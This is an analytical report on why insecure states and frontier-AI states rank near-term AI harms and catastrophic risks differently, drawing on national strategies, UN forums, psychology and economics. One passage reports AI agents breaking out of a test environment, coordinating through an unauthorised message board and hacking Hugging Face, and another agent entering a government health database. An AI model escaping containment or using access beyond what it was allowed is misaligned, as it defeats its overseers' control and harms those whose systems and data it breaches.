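# Why insecure countries rank AI risks differently from the states that build frontier AI

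## The two kinds of AI risk, and how to tell which one a government ranks first

Governments disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to address first. Some put most weight on harm that AI is already doing, such as fake recordings at election time, intrusive surveillance and fraud. Others worry as much or more about disasters that have not yet happened, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that its operators cannot stop. Almost every government now has a reason to take a position. In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

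A common explanation, the crowding-out view, is that countries facing war, poverty or weak institutions focus on current harms and leave catastrophe to states with time to think about it. This view has two main rivals. The builder view is that a country's ranking depends on whether its own companies make advanced AI. The exposure view is that insecure countries have the most to fear from an AI catastrophe because they would be least able to cope with it.

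### Frontier AI, near-term harm and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The boundary moves whenever a better model appears, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for model size or computing power. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

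Very few states have companies that build such models. In 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. These figures come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. These two are the frontier states. The United Kingdom is a partial case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is American.

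Near-term harm is damage from AI already in use. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for instance, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions, according to Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of how African governments talk about AI.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes damage on the scale of a society or the world through mass-casualty misuse, loss of control or an extreme concentration of power. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, named the same three threats to the Security Council in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Mass-casualty misuse would include a person with little training in biology making and releasing a dangerous pathogen with an AI model's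 help. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down.

Iluobe and Selvan divide AI risks differently, into "proximate" and "structural" ones. Their structural category includes the erosion of democratic accountability and dependence on foreign infrastructure as well as misaligned AI, so their finding that African governments neglect structural risk is about more than catastrophe.

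### Where the line blurs

The same technology can pose both kinds of risk, because near-term harm is defined by when it happens and catastrophic risk by its scale. Autonomous weapons already kill people in wars. They would be a catastrophic risk if a small group could launch thousands of them, or if they were used in a crisis between nuclear powers that moved faster than commanders could follow.

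AI-assisted cyberattacks vary in scale in a similar way, from a stolen bank login to an attack on a national power grid. The Panel reports documented cases of criminals using AI in attacks, and it warns that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, greatly widen the range of possible attacks on critical infrastructure. Even false information could cause catastrophic harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on the judgement of 272 experts, respondents on average put the chance of this happening between 2025 and 2030 at 12.8% if governments and companies carried on as before.

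Bengio presents concentration of power as a threat to the whole world. For a ministry that rents its computing power from an American company, it is already a weakness, because the ministry relies on a few foreign suppliers. The Panel notes that a supplier gains coercive power from being able to withdraw its support.

Two incidents in 2026 made the line even harder to draw. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, the Australian prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a database of government health statistics.

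The Panel concluded that the Hugging Face breach combined the three conditions that can lead to loss of control: the agents pursued a goal their developers had not intended, they could act on it, and nothing around them stopped them. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had presented a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery, and that ordinary corporate liability was the better remedy. A government could be equally alarmed by the breach whichever position it took.

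You can tell which kind of AI risk a government ranks first by the outcome it fears and how large that outcome would be. A minister who raises cyberattacks because of fraud is talking about near-term harm, while one who raises them because they could bring down hospitals, banks and electricity together is talking about catastrophic risk.

### Where governments state their priorities

The best-known forums are the AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each produced texts that governments could sign or decline, and the emphasis changed with the host. The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the series of scientific reviews that includes Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

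The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, at France's initiative. Somalia, Pakistan and DR Congo held elected seats that year, so three insecure states could answer the same question there as the United States and China.

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel together with a political counterpart, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the United Nations invites every government. The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so the presence of scientists from Burkina Faso and Pakistan is not evidence of how those governments rank risks. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global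 Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Before then, its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments on a common understanding of which areas come first.

### Inferring a ranking

Governments seldom publish an ordered list of AI risks. Outsiders therefore infer the ranking from what a government writes, says, votes for and pays for, and each kind of evidence can mislead.

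National AI strategies are the most informative texts. Iluobe and Selvan read those of thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. They scored each text for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, working by hand because the collection was too small and varied for automated analysis. They warn that strategies tend to include goals that a government can't carry out. Outsiders also often help to draft strategies, so a paragraph on safety may reflect a donor's concerns as much as the government's. Rwanda, for example, prepared its AI policy with support from the German development agency GIZ and The Future Society, a think tank.

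Speeches have the opposite weakness, since speakers choose what suits the audience. Iluobe and Selvan scored the strategies and public statements of nine countries on safety. Four scored lower in their statements than in their strategies, including Ethiopia, which scored medium-high in its strategy and low in its statements. South Africa scored higher in its statements, and the other four scored the same in both. The safety score also combines every kind of risk, so it cannot show where a government ranks catastrophe. Nigeria's strategy scores "high", but mostly for its treatment of near-term harm.

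A government's silence on AI risk is easy to misread. The Panel cites UN trade and development figures showing that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A government with no strategy and no delegate has not stated which risk it ranks first. It may lack the staff, a shortage the Panel also finds in most advanced economies.

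UN votes are weaker evidence of how a government ranks AI risks than they look, because a resolution covers many subjects and the General Assembly often adopts AI texts without a vote. States also negotiate in blocs. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, earlier represented 134 developing countries in AI talks at the UN, a bloc that includes countries as different as Somalia and Barbados.

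Budgets show what a government will give up to address a risk, but only when the spending is compared with its means. A few million dollars for testing AI models would be trivial for the United States but a real sacrifice for Somalia. States at war also keep much of their military spending secret, which hides the uses of AI that may matter most to them.

New institutions, such as the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded to test models, cost money and are harder to fake. Yet only one African country belongs to the international network of these institutes, and membership depends partly on who was invited. An institution can also exist without doing much. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most relatively well prepared institutionally, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for tasks such as reporting incidents. The assessors used only public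 information and cautioned against treating the result as a ranking of countries.

Another risk is missing out on AI. All thirteen African strategies scored "high" for emphasis on development, whatever they contained on safety. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." A government that thinks this way may rank the AI divide, the gap between countries that have computing power, skills and advanced models and those that do not, above both near-term harm and catastrophe.

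Given these traps, a ranking is credible when several kinds of evidence agree, and most credible when the government paid something for its position.

### Present insecurity and its measures

Present insecurity is pressure that a government faces now from armed conflict or military threat, economic hardship, or weak or contested state institutions.

Researchers usually measure conflict by counting deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, a standard source, records an armed conflict when fighting that involves a state kills at least 25 people in a year, and a war when it kills at least 1,000. For hardship, the usual measure is national income per person, which the World Bank uses to sort economies into four groups. For weak institutions, researchers use indices of state fragility, such as the Fragile States Index, which the Fund for Peace, an American non-profit, builds from twelve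 indicators.

Death counts miss threats that have not yet turned into fighting. South Korea has lived under an armistice with North Korea since 1953 and records almost no battle deaths. The measures can also rank the same country differently. Ukraine has suffered enormous losses since 2022, but it has a functioning state and an income well above Somalia's. An average of the three measures would hide these differences.

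### The four-group comparison

Most insecure countries have no leading AI industry, and the main frontier states are rich or powerful. Comparing Somalia with the United States therefore cannot show whether insecurity or the lack of an industry explains their different priorities. Sorting states by both security and AI industry helps to separate the two explanations. The table shows what each one predicts.

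| Group | Crowding-out view | Builder view | Exposure view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, no leading AI industry: Somalia, DR Congo, Yemen, Nigeria, Pakistan, Ukraine | Near-term harm first | Near-term harm and access to AI first | Catastrophic risk high |
| Calmer, no leading AI industry: Norway, Barbados, Zambia | Catastrophic risk high | Near-term harm and access to AI first | Catastrophic risk lower than in insecure states |
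| Threatened, with a leading AI industry: South Korea, Israel | Near-term harm and military needs first | Catastrophic risk fairly high | Catastrophic risk high, above all misuse by an enemy |
| Frontier states: United States, China, partly the United Kingdom | Catastrophic risk high | Catastrophic risk highest | Catastrophic risk lower than in insecure states |

Norway, Barbados and Zambia are the most useful cases for distinguishing the crowding-out view from the builder view, because they are calm countries with no AI industry. If their governments raise the risk of catastrophe, the more likely explanation is that they have attention to spare. If their statements resemble Somalia's, the more likely explanation is that they lack an AI industry. South Korea and Israel allow the reverse test because they have AI industries but face serious security threats.

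The builder view is about which risks a government pays attention to, and a government may well recognise a catastrophic risk but still refuse limits on its own companies. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) presents a critical version of this view, arguing that institutions in the global North define AI safety around the most advanced models and existential danger, while people in the global South live with automated policing and surveillance.

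The exposure view is the hardest to test because it is mainly a claim about danger, not about how governments rank risks. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams, Florido and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing vulnerabilities could make AI's harms more severe in Africa. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) contains a starker version, in which highly capable AI leaves the global South without economic or political weight because the world no longer needs its labour. A government can face such a danger without knowing it, or can know it and still pursue growth. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) describes how a belief that powerful AI is essential for development could lead poorer countries to relax data and labour rules. The exposure view therefore predicts how a government ranks AI risks only where officials have the information and staff to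 act on the danger.

Some placements are debatable. Zambia is at peace but poor, and it defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020, so it is calm only in the military sense. The United States and China threaten each other, and under a strict reading of the crowding-out view, that rivalry might count as present insecurity.

Finland is the hardest case. By deaths, income and fragility it is among the most secure countries, but it shares a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, and it gave up decades of military non-alignment to join NATO in 2023. Norway also borders Russia, but for only about 200 kilometres in the Arctic, and it has been in NATO since 1949. If Finland ranks AI risks as Norway does, poverty and weak institutions probably matter more than military threat. If its priorities resemble Ukraine's, a military threat alone may change what a government fears from AI, even in a rich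 and well-run state.

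## The view that present danger crowds out distant danger

According to the crowding-out view, a government that expects an invasion, a default or a coup will put its money, its best officials and the cabinet's time into surviving it, and will delay preparing for an AI disaster that may come in ten years. It may do this even if it fully understands the distant risk. Supporters can draw on psychology, the study of post-colonial states and economics to explain why.

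### Why a threatened government might look only at the near future

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events. Elke Weber, who studies how people judge risk, applied the idea to environmental problems, where researchers call it the "finite pool of worry". As worry about one threat grows, worry about others shrinks. People in AI debates usually make the reverse argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination and surveillance. On this view, bombings or the price of bread in an insecure state would use up the worry that loss of control over AI might otherwise attract.

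*Scarcity* (2013), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir, makes the related claim that people who are short of money or time concentrate on the shortage and neglect whatever lies outside it, an effect the book calls tunnelling. The preoccupation also uses up mental capacity that people need for planning and self-control. A household deciding which bill to pay this week may overlook cheap insurance against a disaster next year. By analogy, a finance ministry deciding which creditor to pay may never consider the risks of AI. Writers on AI seldom cite this research directly. They tend to point to the shortage of trained officials, which can cause the same neglect without changing how officials think.

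The political scientist Mohammed Ayoob offered a non-psychological explanation in *The Security Problematic of the Third World* (1991). He objected that Western scholars defined security as protection from attack by other states, although leaders of new states mostly feared threats from inside their own borders. He proposed that a danger counts as a security problem when it could bring down or seriously weaken a state's territory, institutions or ruling regime. Economic and ecological troubles qualify only once they become acute enough to do that, so a famine is not a security problem if the state and its rulers can survive it.

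In *The Third World Security Predicament*, Ayoob (1995) traced this insecurity to the early stage of state-making in post-colonial countries. European states gained control of their territory through centuries of war before other states recognised their sovereignty. Post-colonial states received recognition first. Other governments then expected them to establish control far faster and more peacefully, as Yong-Soo Eun and Amitav Acharya explain in their introduction to Ayoob's *From Regional Security to Global IR* (2024).

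Ayoob did not write about AI, but his test can be applied to its risks. By that test, a faked recording that could set off riots after a disputed election is a security problem, but biased loan software is not. Rulers may even see facial recognition as protection, whatever it does to citizens, and a government under attack may want AI for its army. A government that thinks this way would prioritize only those near-term harms that threaten its survival. It would not have to dismiss catastrophic risks, because Ayoob's definition covers dangers with the potential to bring down a state, and an engineered epidemic or a collapse of the power grid plainly has that potential. The government would ignore such a danger only if it seemed remote.

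Economists call a good a luxury if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they grow richer. The luxury argument, which Iluobe and Selvan also discuss, is that states buy protection from rare disasters only after food, order and electricity. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, formalized the idea in *Life and Growth* (2016). As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In one version of his model, a person with yearly consumption c values a year of life at (bc − 1) times that consumption, where b is a constant for how good it is to be alive. If b = 3, someone with c = 1 would give up about 0.2% of a year's consumption to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing that year of life, while someone ten times richer would give up 2.9%.

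Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI. Under one common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for very fast growth, but if the value falls faster, they would accept very little risk. A poor country has more reason to accept such a risk because extra income still changes lives there.

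Real behaviour is less extreme than the illustration. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman (2017) used studies of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs to estimate that, outside the United States, the value people place on safety rises only slightly faster than income. Poor and rich countries would then spend nearly the same share of income on safety. But a tenth of 1% of national income is about $13 million a year in Somalia and $30 billion in the United States, and a laboratory able to test frontier AI is expensive in any country.

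The luxury argument therefore explains budgets better than speeches, because a government can warn of catastrophe in a UN address and spend almost nothing. In 1961 Ethiopia led the campaign for a General Assembly declaration that using nuclear weapons would be a crime against humanity. Its emperor had survived an attempted coup less than a year earlier, and an armed rebellion was beginning in Eritrea. But nuclear war looked close that year, which may be why a threatened government made time for the issue.

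### How much depends on the expected date

A simple formula captures the effect of timing. Suppose a government has the same chance h of falling in each year and cares only about harm that strikes while it is in power. Its chance of lasting one year is 1 − h, and its chance of lasting t years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times. Compared with the same harm today, a harm t years away therefore has the weight

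w = (1 − h)^t

The table applies the formula to a stable government, with h = 2%, and a precarious one, with h = 15%. Both rates are invented for illustration.

| Years until the harm | Weight for the stable government | Weight for the precarious government | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 17 |

A disaster 20 years away would have to be about 26 times as large as one today to matter equally to the precarious government, but only 1.5 times as large for the stable government. For a disaster three years away, the multiples are 1.6 and 1.1, so most of the difference between the two governments disappears.

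The discounting argument was thus strongest when dangerous AI seemed decades away. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, whose combined answers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. At that distance, the stable government gives a harm almost 200 times the weight that the precarious one does. In November 2026 the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Disaster need not follow, but if the danger arrives within a few years of that capability, even the precarious government has reason to give it most of the weight of a harm today.

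Officials set priorities by when they themselves expect the danger to arrive, and a ministry with no AI specialists may still be relying on an older, later estimate. A shorter timetable also does not give the ministry more staff or money.

The formula also exaggerates how selfish governments are. Norwegian governments often lose elections, so if h is read literally, they should be short-sighted. Yet Norway has saved its oil revenue for future generations in one of the world's largest investment funds, because parties expect to return to office and the civil service stays in place. The relevant h is the chance that the regime or the state breaks down, leaving nobody to carry on the work.

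### Whether one worry displaces another

The Covid-19 pandemic gave psychologists a natural test of the finite pool of worry, since a frightening new threat arrived almost everywhere at once. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers did not change significantly on three of four measures of how serious climate change is. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly surer that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19. For the United Kingdom alone, the two were almost equal.

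Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell. Evensen and colleagues also collected 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom, and the share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Weber, found the same split in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not fall. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, and that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Tweets about climate expressed less fear and anger while Covid cases and deaths were rising, but people can express less fear online without feeling less.

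Limited attention may be enough to crowd distant dangers out of what a government talks about. A minister who fears an AI catastrophe can still leave it out of a speech because a flood or a military offensive needs attention that week. Crowding out would then explain why insecure governments say little about catastrophic risk, but it would not show that they think the risk is small.

The British result may also be a poor guide to AI. By 2020 climate change had been in the news for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. After the 2008 recession, when climate change was a less established worry, Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh had each found economic fears displacing it. Loss of control over AI is a newer idea in most countries, and a crisis may displace it as easily as the recession displaced climate change.

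Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the idea on AI in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom read headlines about AI catastrophe, its current harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms. This is evidence against the view that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI risks. It is weaker evidence about insecure states, where the question is whether a war or a debt crisis crowds out concern about both kinds of AI risk, because a headline is a much weaker pressure than either.

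### Whether scarcity narrows the mind

The main laboratory evidence for tunnelling comes from a game called Angry Blueberries, in which players shoot blueberries at targets. In an experiment published in 2012, Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir gave "poor" players three shots per level and "rich" players 15. Poor players aimed for longer and scored more points per shot. When players could borrow shots at 100% interest, poor players borrowed a much larger share of their budget and did worse as a result. The researchers concluded that scarcity sharpened players' focus and led them to neglect the consequences of borrowing.

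Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, in *An exercise in self-replication*, later repeated all five experiments from their 2012 paper with far larger samples, mostly of about 1,000 people. Of 13 analyses, nine reproduced the original result, two found a much weaker effect and two failed to reproduce it. The finding that scarcity tires the mind was one of the two that failed. In the repeat, the poor players did slightly better than the rich on the follow-up task.

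Tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, accept the scores from Angry Blueberries but reject attentional tunneling as the explanation. Targets disappear once a player hits them, so later shots in a level earn less, with the average falling from 2.81 points on the first shot to 0.69 on the fifteenth. Poor players never reached the lowest-scoring shots, which raised their average. Over the first three shots of each level, rich and poor players scored about equally.

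Poor players borrowed more for an equally simple reason. They ran out of shots, and so could borrow, on 45% of levels, against 2% for the rich. When players could borrow, the poor did so 69% of the time and the rich every time. Tho Pesch and colleagues then ran an experiment that offered rich and poor players insurance against a future loss of points equally often. Both groups bought worthwhile policies at about the same rate, and the poor were better at refusing bad ones.

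The wider literature on scarcity is uneven. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues repeated 20 scarcity studies with samples 2.5 times the original size and got statistically significant results in four (*Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, 2021). In a correction the next year, they withdrew one of the failed replications because its materials differed from those in the original study, and noted that two of the 20 original results had not been significant either. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, with Jiaying Zhao, disputed the audit in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023).

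Three of the four successes concerned money, and one of those was about time horizons. In *Stuck in Time* (2016), Warren Bickel and colleagues found that a sudden loss of income shortened the period over which people valued rewards.

Evidence from poor communities is mixed too. For *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences*, Huang and Zhu (2026) surveyed 468 people in two historically poor counties of Yunnan, in south-west China. Those who felt shorter of money reported weaker planning, and weaker planners gave less weight to future payments. These are correlations, and planning was measured by people's own answers to two questions. In an experiment reported in *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* (2026), people in Yunnan who were prompted to think about urgent financial needs scored lower on a reasoning test, 54.6% against 61.5%. The same prompt made no meaningful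 difference in Shaanxi, in the north.

Uncertainty may distract people more than poverty does. Guilherme Lichand and Anandi Mani, in *Cognitive Droughts* (2020), studied Brazilian farmers who depend on rain. Low rainfall weakened the farmers' self-control and attention, while being short of cash before payday had no such effect except in the poorest regions. If officials react like these farmers, an unpredictable war would distract them more than steady poverty would.

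Together, the experiments give some support to the idea that money trouble shifts people's preferences towards the present, but little to the stronger claim that it keeps them from noticing useful information about the future.

### From individuals to ministries

All these studies observed individuals, but a state can divide its work. Ukraine's health officials can track epidemics while its generals fight. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that governments handle many problems at once through specialised departments, but that top leaders take them up roughly one at a time. Officials can join an expert network or draft safety rules for laboratories without involving the cabinet. New spending and treaties usually need cabinet attention, so a crisis that occupies top leaders would delay those most.

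Division of labour fails when a state has too few officials. In a small or collapsing administration, one person may cover telecommunications, data protection, cybercrime and AI. It also fails when one ruler makes every decision, and the findings about individuals apply more readily to such states. A president who spends each day dealing with a rebellion will not get to AI, and nobody below him can act without him.

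The criticism of the blueberry game describes most ministries better than the theory it undermines. Poor players borrowed more often because the game put them in that position more often. In the same way, an indebted ministry faces more emergencies and has fewer options in each, even if its officials think as clearly and as far ahead as Norway's do. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, by Cecil Abungu and co-authors, makes its case to governments in this position, which would have little point if hardship made officials unable to consider the subject.

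The evidence better fits the explanation that insecurity mainly uses up a government's time, money and staff than the explanation that it narrows officials' thinking. If so, paying for a small team of specialists could change a government's position while the crisis continues. If insecurity instead narrowed officials' thinking, briefing them about catastrophic risk would achieve little until the crisis had passed. The resource explanation also implies that insecure governments will seldom raise catastrophic risk themselves, but will often take it seriously when someone else has put it on the agenda and done the preparatory work.

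## The view that governments rank risks by whether they build AI

On the builder view, a country without a frontier developer would put near-term harm and access to AI first even if it were at peace and had enough money and officials. Supporters of this view can argue that such a country can do little alone to prevent an AI catastrophe and employs few people who study loss of control. They can add that it would lose large benefits if the spread of AI slowed, and that it has grounds to distrust rules drafted by the countries already ahead.

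### What a government can change on its own

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer and therefore cannot "regulate at the point of model creation". It can still set conditions on how companies sell and use models within its borders, provided its market or regional influence is large enough for them to care. The United States and China have the developers, their staff and most of their data centres within reach of their own courts, while Kenya's government usually encounters a model only after its release.

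The benefit of spending on a risk is roughly the chance of the harm times its cost times the share of the risk that the spending removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-enabled fraud costs a country $400 million a year and that a $10 million police unit would cut it by 5%, saving $20 million. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would cost the country $50 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $500 million a year, more than the loss from fraud. But if spending $10 million on testing foreign models removed only one ten-thousandth of that risk, it would save $50,000. A government that believed catastrophe was the bigger danger would therefore still fund the police unit.

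The calculation changes when governments act together. If 50 such countries each paid $10 million, and their joint conditions on access to their markets removed 5% of the risk, each would save $25 million. That is slightly more than the police unit saves, although each country would gain even more if only the other 49 paid. The argument from lack of leverage therefore implies small national budgets for catastrophic risk, but it is compatible with joint appeals. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when it began a campaign at the UN in 1958 that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later.

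The argument also applies better to prevention than to preparation. A health ministry can stockpile protective equipment, and a power company can keep manual controls working, without OpenAI's cooperation. These measures also help in ordinary epidemics and blackouts, so a government could be preparing for part of an AI catastrophe even if its budget includes nothing for AI.

### Who would brief the minister

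Frontier companies train people whom governments can later hire. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which studies chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks and autonomous AI systems, recruited senior researchers who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A British minister can ask them about the risk of losing control of AI. In a country with no such companies, a minister's AI adviser is more likely to be a telecommunications regulator or a data-protection lawyer.

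Kenya is the only African country in the network of AI safety institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the network's ten members did in its joint tests. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and labelled test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any model itself, though Adan and colleagues note that it may have been able to run the tests alone. Kenya's tasks were about near-term harm, but it may not have chosen how the topics were divided.

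They also studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or access to models were at best partly independent. According to UN figures they cite, 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

According to the crowding-out view, war and poverty cause the shortage of specialists, so the shortage should ease as a country recovers. If expertise instead grows around frontier companies, peace alone would not bring it to Somalia, and even a rich country would have to work to acquire it.

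### What slower spread would cost

In *AI and the Global South*, Danish (2026) writes that "expanding digital access remains the primary challenge" for most developing nations. Danish is a programme officer at the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva. About 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 23% in low-income countries, and closing the gap by 2030 would cost between $2.6 trillion and $2.8 trillion. Countries that fail to close it risk becoming "passive recipients of AI", supplying data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere.

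Danish writes that governments expose people to AI's harms if they move too fast and "get left behind" if they move too slowly. The second danger is more serious where AI would fill a gap that nothing else fills. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives for every 1,000 people, far below the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal care. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to put AI tools in 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If such a tool works, a year's delay does little harm in Oslo, where a patient can see a doctor, but much more in a village without one.

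Danish's analysis of AI's harms focuses on lost jobs, wider wage gaps and the exploitation of people who label training data. Danish raises catastrophe in the conclusion, quoting Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on threats to humanity, before turning to AI's opportunities for countries ready to use them. The paper also lists addressing AI risks as a short-term priority, alongside building skills. Its views are Danish's own, and the South Centre's member states have not endorsed them.

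The access argument is weakest where it assumes that limits on frontier AI would slow the spread of ordinary AI. One of Danish's own examples is PlantVillage Nuru, an application that identifies crop pests and diseases without an internet connection. A cap on training the next generation of frontier models would not affect it. But a ban on publishing the most capable open models, which anyone can download and adapt, could seriously reduce access, and so could a testing requirement that only the largest companies could afford. A finance ministry that can't tell which kind of rule is under discussion has some reason to be wary of them all.

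### Rules written by those already ahead

In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (July 2026), the South Centre called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the global South and said that "a handful of large economies" should not decide its governance alone. It asked for national control over training data, a global fund for AI infrastructure and compulsory sharing of technology. It mentioned safety when it asked that developing countries help set standards and evaluation methods, but it did not name a particular catastrophe to prevent.

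Civil-society groups were blunter in a joint statement to the Dialogue on 3 July 2026. It came from the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, coalitions of 45 and 26 organisations (CADE, *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, 2026). "The emerging AI order lacks legitimacy," they wrote in the text republished by CIPESA (2026), a digital-policy organisation in East and Southern Africa that belongs to the Alliance. They objected that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity while the South supplies labour, minerals, land and water.

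The coalitions want a worldwide halt to the uses of AI that they consider most dangerous to human rights. Their examples include autonomous weapons, spyware, social scoring and software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Governments can already buy or build all of these. The coalitions also want to apply to AI a principle from climate negotiations, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country shares a duty but those with more wealth and more blame do more. Rich states would then pay for infrastructure and models in the South. The coalitions also want a public computing facility modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

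Loss of control does not appear in the statement. However, the coalitions do ask developers to follow the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for inaction. That rule would justify strict limits on frontier AI if governments applied it to those systems. These groups do not speak for governments, and some of the states they come from use the surveillance tools the groups want to stop.

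These complaints reflect a fear of gatekeeping, meaning the use of safety rules to keep control of AI in the hands of a few states or companies. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. Countries that attract the most investment have the strongest companies and research institutes, which shape technical standards that protect those countries' lead. Many diplomats know the precedent of the nuclear treaty that Ireland sought, which allowed five states to keep their weapons while the others gave up the right to build any. The five have yet to disarm.

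Safety research gives the distrust some support. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found none that named Black communities. But only 28 of the papers (1.3%) dealt with catastrophic risk, which weakens the complaint that safety researchers are preoccupied with doomsday.

### Safety tests that miss African conditions

A government may also doubt that foreign safety tests would protect its own people. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, argue that most such tests assume the conditions of rich countries. They compared how developers and lawmakers define severe harm, described how a danger combines with local weaknesses, and matched forecasting methods to conditions such as conflict and poor connectivity, but they did not run models.

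Their evidence is about the places where people will use AI. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and about 1% of the world's health data comes from Africa. A developer may count on a human supervisor to stop an AI agent that goes wrong, but the supervisor can't if the connection has failed.

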